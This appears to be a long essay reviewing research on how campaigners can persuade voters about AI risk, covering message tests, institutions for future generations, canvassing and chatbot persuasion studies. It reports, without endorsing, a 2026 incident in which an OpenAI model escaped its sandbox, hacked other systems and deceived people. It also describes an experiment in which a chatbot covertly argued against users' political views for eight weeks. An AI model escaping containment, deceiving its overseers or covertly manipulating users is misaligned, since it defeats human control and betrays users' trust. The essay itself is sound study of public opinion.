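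Later tests support Alexander's view of the label. In pilot studies from November 2024, Rethink Priorities asked roughly 2,100 American adults how much they liked various terms, descriptions or both. Longtermism did worst in every format, while "global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well. Longtermism also came last among roughly 1,200 British adults, and the researchers estimated that about 70% would prefer the next least popular idea, effective giving, to it. The tests used only one description of longtermism, which mentioned a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", and people who like an idea won't necessarily support a law based on it. The results also support MacAskill's warning about armchair reasoning, because prediction markets got four of six results wrong.

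### Dangers within a lifetime and slower ones

Short timelines make Alexander's approach easier. When he wrote in 2022, he relied on a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, even an elderly voter has a personal stake. Even if full automation comes in 2040, Erdil's median date, most voters can expect to be alive, so they don't need to think about distant descendants to care. But a personal danger isn't automatically persuasive. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test with 1,063 people, existential risk was the weakest AI theme.

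The approach also depends on the risk being fairly high. One commenter on Alexander's post considered a 1-in-1,000 risk from AI over 30 years. Spread evenly, the annual risk would be about a quarter of an American's risk of dying on the roads. A voter who accepts that number might support cheap precautions but has little selfish reason to put AI first, though a longtermist still would.

The appeal to voters' own lives fails for slower dangers. Suppose a $400 billion programme achieves Shulman and Thornley's risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, but against a catastrophe a hundred years away. The $1.27 trillion benefit shrinks to about $66 billion at a discount rate of 3%, and to about $1.5 billion at 7%. The programme would cost far more than it was worth at either rate, and hardly any of today's voters would live to benefit. The same problem affects efforts to keep risk low permanently,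 or to prevent a lasting tyranny that might take a century to form. To win support for such efforts, campaigners need voters to care about people who don't exist yet.

### Experiments with appeals to future generations

Many people say they care about future generations. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility to future generations*, analysed surveys of 109,513 Europeans from 2009 to 2011. In 33 of 34 countries, most respondents favoured reforms that would help future generations, even if this left people living now somewhat worse off. Agreement was almost unrelated to whether people were on the left or the right. But the question named no particular sacrifice, so respondents could agree without committing to one.

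The same researchers then ran an experiment with 3,175 Americans. They randomly assigned people to one of five tasks or to a control group that wrote about their daily routines, then measured support for environmental policies on a six-point scale. Participants could also give away part of a $10 prize they might win.

| Task | Change in policy support | Effect size (d) | Change in donation |
|---|---|---|---|
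| Write to someone who will be 28 in 2050 | +0.19 | 0.18 | +$0.49 |
| Read a passage from MacAskill's book on longtermism | +0.15 | 0.14 | +$0.14 |
| Write about the legacy they want to leave | +0.11 | 0.11 | +$0.26 |
| Watch a video about preserving the Grand Canyon | +0.10 | 0.10 | +$0.23 |
| Write about sacrifices by past generations | +0.03 | 0.02 | +$0.16 |

Only the letter and the book passage had statistically significant effects on policy support, and only the letter had one on donations. The effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers. A d of 0.18 means that a randomly chosen letter writer would be more supportive than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the letter had no effect.

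*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in a much larger study, which tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policy by 2.6 points out of 100, the most of any approach. It worked on nearly everyone, including many climate sceptics, whereas stirring up negative emotions made sceptics less supportive. But the letter seemed to reduce the number of trees people earned through a tedious task, perhaps because writing had used up their time.

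These results are encouraging but hard to use in a campaign. Few voters will write a letter to the future, and an advert is closer to the Grand Canyon video, which had no clear effect on policy support. Both experiments concerned the environment and measured opinion within minutes. The letter in the American study was also addressed to a child already born, who could be the participant's own. This fits the argument in *On the prospects of longtermism*, where Persson and Savulescu (2024) doubt that longtermist values will take lasting hold while people favour themselves and those close to them. Campaigners would probably do better to talk about children and grandchildren than about the next million years.

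### Giving future people a voice in government

Another approach is to build concern for future people into government, so that protecting them depends less on persuading voters each time. Tyler John and William MacAskill's *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021) proposes research institutes inside government, assessments of how new laws would affect posterity, and assemblies of randomly chosen citizens with a duty to consider future generations. Its most ambitious proposal is a separate house of the legislature to represent future generations.

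Some evidence suggests that a designated spokesperson for future generations can change decisions. *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), by Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues, describes a laboratory game in which groups of three could take more money for themselves and leave less for the next group. Only 28% of groups chose the option that was fair to later groups, compared with 60% when one member had instructions to speak for those later groups. The sums were small, and participants did not face re-election.

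In practice, offices set up to represent future generations have often been weak or short-lived. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations who could comment on bills, but it appointed no successor when the first term ended. Hungary set up an independent ombudsman in 2008 but made the post subordinate to its general ombudsman a few years later. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, under a law that requires public bodies to consider the long term. The commissioner can investigate and recommend, but can't block a decision.

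Shulman and Thornley's objection to longtermist policy would also apply to a stronger body, because voters could abolish it as soon as it required serious sacrifices from them. A weak body may survive but achieve little. New institutions also take years to gain influence, so they are much better suited to slow dangers than to advanced AI that could arrive in 2027 or 2028.

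## Which AI dangers to talk about: extinction, lost jobs or harm to children

A campaigner who appeals to the interests of people alive today still has to choose which danger to talk about. AI might kill a voter's family, take the voter's job or encourage a troubled teenager to commit suicide. In tests so far, messages about lost jobs and harm to children have mostly done better than messages about extinction, but laws against those harms may do nothing to prevent extinction.

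### What the message tests found

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the November 2025 paper in which existential risk was the weakest theme, makes the fullest case for leading with immediate harms. Its four authors work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

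On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, picked at random. Respondents chose the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one least likely to. This method, called maximum difference scaling, scores a message by how often people choose it as most likely rather than least likely. A score of zero means people made both choices equally often.

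Messages about lost jobs scored highest, and those about harm to children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed modestly, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

A ranking like this shows which messages people prefer. It can't show how much any of them would persuade someone, because the study had no comparison group that saw no messages. Each vote for a best message comes with a vote for a worst one, so some messages have to score below zero even if all 18 are excellent. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a theme. One message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality lowered the mental health average, which would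 otherwise have been about zero. Three poor messages about extinction could have lowered that theme's average too.

The authors' employers also have an interest in finding messages that campaigns can use. The ranking may still be right, but a test by outsiders would be more convincing. Respondents also only reported what would make them act. In two experiments with 14,779 people, described in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI models persuaded some participants to sign real petitions and give money to charity. But they found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and the effects on behaviour. Adverts may work differently from conversations with a chatbot, but the result is a reason to be wary of choosing a message because people say it would motivate them.

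A British trial from March 2026 produced a similar ranking with a different method. According to the essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms, then measured how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the essay doesn't break the signatures down by harm. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

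Extinction has come last in two countries. The case for talking about jobs is weaker, because a message about jobs can change people's opinions without clearly making them more willing to act. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and automation in late 2024. Some first read a fictitious politician's statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised this by 6.7 percentage points. It had no clear effect on willingness to sign a petition, while the optimistic and balanced statements reduced it by 3 to 3.5 points.

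About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again around two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on the policies they wanted. The focus groups in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggest one reason worry about jobs might not lead to action. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

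### Why extinction may be hard to talk about

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives three psychological explanations for the poor results:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend the beliefs they already hold and push the subject away. A slogan about everyone dying would get attention and then provoke this defence.
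- **Underestimating exponential growth.** People find it hard to picture something that keeps doubling. A scenario in which AI builds better AI, faster each time, therefore feels unrealistic to them.
- **Lacking a personal connection.** People engage more with information that they can relate to their own lives. Parents can imagine losing a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and those who have seen one in a film may treat the idea as fiction.

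The paper acknowledges that these explanations come from research on other subjects and that nobody had tested them directly on AI. Its own results fit the third explanation best. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. The paper considers a similar case, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. It argues that viewers could relate to the film because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

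If that is right, messages about extinction do badly because people have nothing to compare it with, and a real incident could change this. The October 2025 test took place before the AI incidents of 2026, so it couldn't have detected such a change.

### A sequence from present harms to catastrophe

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held before and after the full extent of one of those incidents came to light. In a dial test, participants listen to a speech or watch a video, turning a dial up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Researchers average the readings for each moment to find the sentence where the audience lost interest, and a discussion afterwards helps to explain why.

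Engagious ran its sessions on four days in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The July script began with harms people already knew about and then warned of catastrophe, citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

Between the rounds, more details emerged about an OpenAI model that had escaped from its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it. The model had hacked other systems, in an incident named after the AI platform Hugging Face, and had engaged in deception. For August, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what happened. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The revised script worked with men and women of both ideologies in this order:

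1. Present problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children, privacy and dehumanisation.
2. The Hugging Face incident.
3. Future dangers, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, or AI itself threatens humanity.
4. Specific laws, including government testing, incident reports, an off switch and tighter export controls on AI chips.

Conservatives accepted these laws more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that China would carry on while America held back, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals liked the laws but doubted that anyone would enforce them properly.

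The report doesn't give the size of the groups. In a group of ten, one person's answer shifts the result by 10 points, and even a random sample of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 points. Focus groups aren't random samples, and participants hear each other's opinions. The August script also had other differences from the July one. It included an admission that AI danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a weak claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular one that AI is dehumanising. So the incident may not have caused all of the improvement. Groups like these are good for finding a promising script and learning why an earlier one failed, but it would take a randomised trial to find out whether the new one changes many minds.

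Still, the result fits the idea that people need something concrete. If fear of death were the main obstacle, a frightening true story should have made the audience more defensive.

The July groups also supported the proposed laws whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. A campaign for an off switch may therefore not need to convince voters that AI could cause extinction, but a campaign for a long international slowdown probably does, because voters would have to give up some of AI's benefits. Fear of unemployment could also build support for a slowdown, but that support might disappear if the government offered generous payments to people who lost their jobs.

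### Testing quotations and named policies

A campaign eventually needs voters to support a particular law as well as agree with a general message. In January 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws, published a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. Toscano and Stone (2026) report in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* that voters read quotations from five public figures without knowing who had said them.

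| Unnamed speaker | Main idea of the quotation | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must exercise moral judgement | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | America must cut red tape to help its companies win | 35% |
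| Marc Andreessen, AI investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

None of the quotations mentioned extinction, so the test can't show how extinction compares with jobs as a message. The quotations also differed in length, tone and what they asked for. The Pope's is hard to object to, while Hawley's is an angry attack. In the British trial, anger predicted action, so the statement with the most agreement may not be the one that gets people to act.

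Campaigners can learn more from a question about penalties, in which Toscano and Stone asked whether AI companies should face major fines in five situations. Support was 70% if AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. It was only 43% if AI gave wrong answers to a student's homework questions. Voters took a rogue AI as seriously as a teenager's suicide when asked about a specific event for which a company could be held responsible.

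The survey also included a randomised experiment in which each respondent considered a Democratic or Republican candidate with one AI policy: making companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for data centres' power supplies. None of these policies addressed AI takeover. Both Trump and Harris voters were more likely to support a candidate who backed liability. This is good evidence that liability for harming children is popular in both parties, although people often misjudge what would change their vote.

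Battiston and colleagues also asked people about specific policies after they had read the economic statements. Each statement, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, which suggests that getting people to think about AI can matter as much as what a campaign tells them about it. But support for a tax on robots was clearly higher among people who had read the pessimistic statement than among those who had read the optimistic one.

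Mentioning loss of control directly doesn't seem to put voters off a moderate law. In June the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they preferred no regulation or mandatory safety standards to stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control. They preferred the standards by 78% to 8%. But none of these studies tests whether a message about extinction or one about jobs wins more support for the same bill, which is what a campaigner most needs to know.

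### Whether proximate harms lead to useful laws

The argument for leading with near-term harms is that they make AI matter more to voters, who then press politicians to pass laws that also lower existential risk. There is some evidence for the first step. In August 2025, news coverage of the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who had confided in a chatbot, led to a surge in searches for "AI suicide". Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they had been close to zero until then, even after the 2023 statement on extinction. But search data is volatile, a limitation noted in the paper, and people who search for AI regulation may not vote on the issue.

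The last step is much weaker. Suppose a chatbot tells a diabetic to stop taking insulin, the patient dies, and legislators ban chatbots from giving medical advice. The ban would do almost nothing to prevent an AI takeover, because an AI company could comply by adding a filter that refuses medical questions. The model behind the filter would be as capable as before, and the company could still train a more powerful one and use it internally for AI research.

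The ban could even make things worse. Patients who can't easily see a doctor would lose a source of help, and might blame people who campaign for AI safety. Under Wlezien's thermostat model, a well-publicised ban would also satisfy some of the public's demand for regulation. However, the regulator enforcing the ban would hire people who understand AI, and legislators could later give the regulator more powers. That might help over twenty years, but not much if AI takes over AI research in 2027.

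The same death could lead to a better law. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends using stories about proximate harms to win safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers. These could apply to medical errors and to attempts by AI to escape control. A campaign could prepare similar alternatives for other complaints, as these examples illustrate:

| Complaint | Law with little effect on takeover | Law that might reduce the risk |
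|---|---|---|
| Chatbots give bad medical advice | Ban on medical advice | Independent tests for medical errors and for deception |
| Chatbots harm children | Age limits | Liability for any serious harm the developer could have prevented |
| AI takes jobs | Reports of layoffs caused by AI | Reports of how far companies have automated their own AI research |
| Data centres raise electricity bills | Local building bans | National inspections of what the largest data centres are running |

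The laws in the last column could fail too. A test before public release misses a dangerous model that a company keeps for itself. A test for medical errors won't find deception unless the rules also require testing for it, and voters angry about a patient's death have no particular reason to insist on that. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* recognises that campaigns could stall at age limits or parental controls, and that communicators and policymakers would have to work deliberately for anything broader.

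If a campaign about immediate harms is four times as likely to win a law as one about extinction, its law must reduce existential risk at least roughly a quarter as much for the campaign to be the better choice. A law requiring independent testing of AI might do that, but a ban on AI medical advice wouldn't, however many voters it attracted.

The best precedent is Britain's Online Safety Act. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a lot of harmful material on social media, died in 2017. Her father spoke publicly about the algorithms that had shown it to her, and the debate gradually shifted from bad content to how companies design their platforms. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points out that the resulting law went far beyond the original problem. Ministers can add new priority offences, and the regulator, Ofcom, can extend its codes without a new act of Parliament.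 But the essay says its least proven claim is that such laws overlap with the rules needed for the most powerful AI. Parliament also didn't pass the Act until 2023, six years after Molly's death, and a campaign of that length starting in 2026 would end in 2032.

A recent American bill is less encouraging. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop building data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and prevent it from raising utility prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* notes that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective". Congress could therefore end the halt with a law that helped workers and cut electricity bills but barely addressed AI takeover. Sanders spoke at length about existential risk when announcing the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs.

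In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht objects to creating public pressure that safety advocates can't control. Environmental groups and trade unions have bigger lobbies and more supporters, so Leicht expects them to get their way when a coalition has to choose between its aims. This is especially a problem for the environmental message that did best in the British trial. The writer Andy Masley, who worries about advanced AI, thinks the backlash against data centres could encourage more people to think seriously about AI but probably won't make it safer by itself. Blocking a data centre in one town doesn't reduce the danger if the company builds it elsewhere.

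### Leaving extinction unnamed

Some advocates go further and avoid mentioning the danger that worries them most. Segerie, who would rather persuade officials than voters, describes how about ten civil society organisations made a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for "red lines" that AI must never cross. Their submission referred repeatedly to a "shared understanding of unacceptable risks" but named none, not even cyberattacks. They wanted to start a conversation and feared that officials who disagreed about one danger would dismiss the whole submission. Segerie's think tank argued for naming the risks, hesitated for two weeks, and then sent its own submission, which named them.

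In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie argues that such caution leaves policymakers unaware of the problem. If the organisations that know most about AI takeover never bring it up, an official can reasonably conclude that it isn't a serious concern. Of the 1,534 submissions to the United Nations consultation, 518 mentioned "cyber" and only 15 mentioned "superintelligence", though we can't tell how many of the organisations were hiding their views and how many didn't share the concern. At a recent G7 meeting, child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda, and the ministers' declaration left out loss of control. This shows that governments can take a more immediate harm seriously without going on to consider the larger danger.

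Segerie also warns that a recommendation is fragile if nobody knows the reason for it. An official who supports independent testing only to prevent bad medical advice may agree to exempt models that the public can't use. To someone worried about an AI takeover, those could be the most important models to test.

Segerie accepts part of the case for tact. In a first meeting, an adviser may agree to a useful measure that doesn't require believing in catastrophe, and bluntness could end the conversation. Segerie also thinks that starting with jobs or mental health may be the best way to reach people. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether advocates ever mention the main danger. Those who never do also risk seeming dishonest if voters later discover the campaign's real purpose.

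Talking about extinction doesn't seem to distract the public from harms that AI is already causing, though critics often claim it does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read news headlines about existential risk, while others read headlines about present harms or benefits, or no headlines. In two of the three studies, the existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which remained higher than concern about existential risk. In one study, people who read them expected the effects of present harms to be less serious, but a larger follow-up didn't repeat this result.

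Politicians who already understand the catastrophic risk from AI may need voters to raise it. PauseAI, which campaigns openly about this risk, reports that a member of the European Parliament agreed with its position but could not act without public support. Voters who asked only for safer chatbots would not have helped that politician much.

### Linking jobs to loss of control

Campaigners can also present extinction as an extreme case of something voters already dislike. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that loss of control is a natural extension of lost jobs and concentrated power. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls lost jobs, surveillance and data centres the "symptoms" of an underlying problem, which is a small group of investors and executives whom nobody holds to account. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about extinction,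 says, "we have to take side roads to get to the destination".

A campaigner might start with a company that replaces its accountants with AI to save money. Its managers then depend on work they can no longer check. AI companies do the same with their own researchers, until AI is designing its successors and no person fully understands them. By then, an AI company may be unable to correct a system that pursues the wrong goal. At each step, people hand over more decisions, and it becomes harder to take them back.

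Some voters seem ready for this argument. In the Seismic Foundation's 2025 research in five countries, one of the most promising groups was well-educated people who used AI eagerly but feared for their jobs. In focus groups, they described AI in the workplace as part of a wider loss of control. When Clearer Thinking ranked 16 worries about AI, authoritarian control was in the top three, along with misinformation and scams.

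The link between job losses and losing control of AI has limits, though. An AI that obeyed its owners perfectly could still put millions of people out of work, and making AI more obedient could give those owners even more power. A takeover could also happen before unemployment rises much, especially if AI companies automate their own research first. Someone who hears only about greedy billionaires may want to tax them or put the government in charge of their systems, but neither would make the systems controllable. Campaigners therefore need to explain that the companies might lose control of their AI. They could check whether people have understood this by asking what the government should do next. If most answers are about unemployment benefits, people have taken in only the part about jobs.

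## How far a conversation, an advert or a talk changes a voter's mind

Whether campaigners can make enough voters care in time depends on how many people a message wins over, and rankings of messages don't measure that. Researchers have measured it for door-knocking, adverts and, more recently, chatbots, and found effects ranging from zero to over 20 percentage points. The largest effects mostly come from studies that paid participants for their attention and asked for their opinions minutes later.

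### How researchers measure persuasion

The simplest way to measure persuasion is to ask people whether a message changed their mind. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, tried this with educational material on catastrophic risks, and 79% of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes with it. But people who have just read a warning can guess what answer the researcher hopes for, and they may misremember what they thought before. Asking the same question before and after the message solves only the memory problem.

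Random assignment is more reliable. A researcher uses chance to decide who gets the message and who joins a control group, which gets nothing or something irrelevant. The groups are then alike on average, so a large difference in their later answers almost certainly comes from the message:

effect = average answer with the message − average answer without it

Suppose support for an off-switch law rises from 60% to 68% among people who watch a video, and from 60% to 63% in the control group. The video's effect is the 5-point difference between the groups. The researcher has to question both groups again weeks later to find out whether the effect lasts.

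Detecting small effects requires very large experiments. If opinion is evenly split, a researcher needs about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, and about 39,000 in each group for a 1-point effect.

Studies report persuasion in units that are easy to confuse. A rise of 10 percentage points in support means that, on balance, one person in ten has changed sides, but a rise of 10 points on a 100-point scale of agreement could mean that everyone agrees slightly more and nobody has changed sides. Researchers also report effects in standard deviations, written as d, to compare studies that asked different questions.

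People are poor judges of what will persuade them or others. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which ratings of a message's persuasiveness rarely correlated with how far it changed opinions.

### Adverts and canvassing in elections

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Their best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Most voters already know by then which party they prefer.

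Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns did persuade voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked unusually hard to identify persuadable voters. Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran early experiments to find which kinds of voter responded, then concentrated on those. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this approach won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters from polls and intuition. A campaign on AI risk could copy the method if it had enough time and money for the early experiments.

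Contact long before election day also changed voters' minds when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded. Campaigners who persuade voters in early 2027 therefore can't count on their support in November 2028 without contacting them again.

The estimate of zero doesn't cover primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow a party label and contact can persuade them. A voter can also change their mind about an off switch without changing their vote. But adverts have small effects even on opinions. In 59 experiments on political adverts for a 2020 paper, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck found that the average advert changed how much people liked a candidate by about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was similarly small whatever the advert said and whoever watched it.

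### Deep canvassing

In deep canvassing, a slower kind of doorstep conversation, the canvasser asks what the voter thinks, doesn't judge the answer, and swaps stories with the voter about their lives. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla reported that one conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people in Miami for at least three months, which is unusually long for political persuasion.

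Their 2020 paper *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* tested whether the stories mattered. Canvassers who gave voters only arguments about unauthorised immigrants had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged stories with voters, attitudes improved by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. At that size, a randomly chosen voter who had the conversation would be more favourable than one who hadn't about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the conversation had no effect.

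It isn't obvious how to use deep canvassing for AI risk. The conversations work partly by reminding voters of a time when someone judged or excluded them, and no voter has lived through an AI takeover. Many people have lost a job or watched a child become absorbed in a chatbot, so the method may suit those harms better. Arguments alone failed, which is worrying for campaigners who rely mostly on argument. However, most voters have heard far more about immigration than about losing control of AI, so a new argument about AI may be more likely to change their minds.

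### Conversations with chatbots

The largest experiments on persuasive conversation now use AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 British adults, whom they paid to take part. Most discussed a political issue with an AI model instructed to argue for one side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the leading models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. In the part of the study that followed up a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

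Models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. When told to do so, they moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to use deep canvassing was less effective than that basic instruction, and tailoring the conversation to the person added less than half a point. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which is a serious drawback for a campaign that depends on trust.

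Choices between candidates are harder to change. Hause Lin and colleagues measured how far chatbots could shift them in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved Harris supporters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved the other side's supporters by around 10 points.

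Chatbots' only persuasive advantage may be that they hold people's attention. Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that interactive or personally tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025). Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher who supported cheaper college tuition for unauthorised immigrants. Both raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later.

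A campaign that uses a chatbot can probably admit it without becoming less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about obscure policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved support by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, and telling people that an AI had written them made no significant difference. The 10-point figure may overstate the effect, because the study compared answers before and after reading and had no control group that read no message.

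### Eight weeks of hints or one open conversation

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot that people could talk to about whatever they liked. They had 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued subtly against each voter's view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) in a randomly chosen group, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

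| Effect, compared with no persuasion | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point change in support for a monthly payment could easily be chance.

One reason for the gap is that many people in the covert group never encountered the arguments. The researchers chose basic income because it comes up naturally when people discuss work or money, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered basic income.

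That can't be the whole explanation. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing an argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on people who heard one because they were in that group was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People who heard more of the covert arguments were no more persuaded than people who heard fewer. The covert arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

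Some of the remaining difference is probably due to persuasion fading over time, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the covert arguments might have come weeks before the final survey. The covert effect was about 0.10 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert argument within a day of that survey. But people weren't randomly assigned to that group, so the comparison is only suggestive.

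Some participants noticed the covert persuasion. They were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

### Getting people to listen

A campaign about AI risk would argue openly, but it also has to find listeners. Its effect on public opinion is roughly:

average effect = share who pay attention × effect on those people × share of the effect that lasts

If a conversation moves listeners' opinions by 21 points, reaches 1% of voters, and 40% of the effect lasts, public opinion shifts by 0.01 × 21 × 0.4, or about 0.08 points. Making the conversation slightly more persuasive would barely change that total, but reaching ten times as many voters would raise it to about 0.8 points.

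Listeners are hard to recruit. Chen and colleagues ran Facebook and Instagram adverts offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the adverts, 73 (less than 1%) typed at least two messages.

Popular entertainers already have an audience. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 got just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million.

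The careers organisation 80,000 Hours did even better with a film about the forecast *AI 2027*. Chana Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, reports that the team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views and got 8.9 million. The film cost about $160,000 including staff time, or roughly 2 cents a view, and viewers watched for just under ten minutes on average. If it lastingly persuaded one viewer in a thousand, that would be 8,900 people at about $18 each. But nobody knows whether it did, and Messinger says the team lacks good data on who watches and whether they behave differently afterwards. The film was also an unusual hit, and the team's next one cost about 6 cents a view.

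### Articles and videos about AI risk

There is less research on AI risk itself. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment, done for a master's degree at Oxford, that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a fearful, hopeful or mixed article about AI catastrophe, or to a control group. The fearful article raised people's sense of the danger most, with 9% of its readers calling the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

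All three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator, with no significant difference between them. The hopeful article may have made up for its gentler tone by convincing readers that regulation would work. A campaign for a law should therefore probably explain how the law would help as well as how bad things could get. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so another difference between them could explain the results.

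Most other studies compare answers before and after, without a control group. In April 2023, Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* tested seven news articles and videos, each on 50 Americans. Average estimates of the chance of human extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, with the largest rise after an article in *Time* by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Items from outlets that participants trusted tended to have larger effects, but groups of 50 are too small to rank the items reliably.

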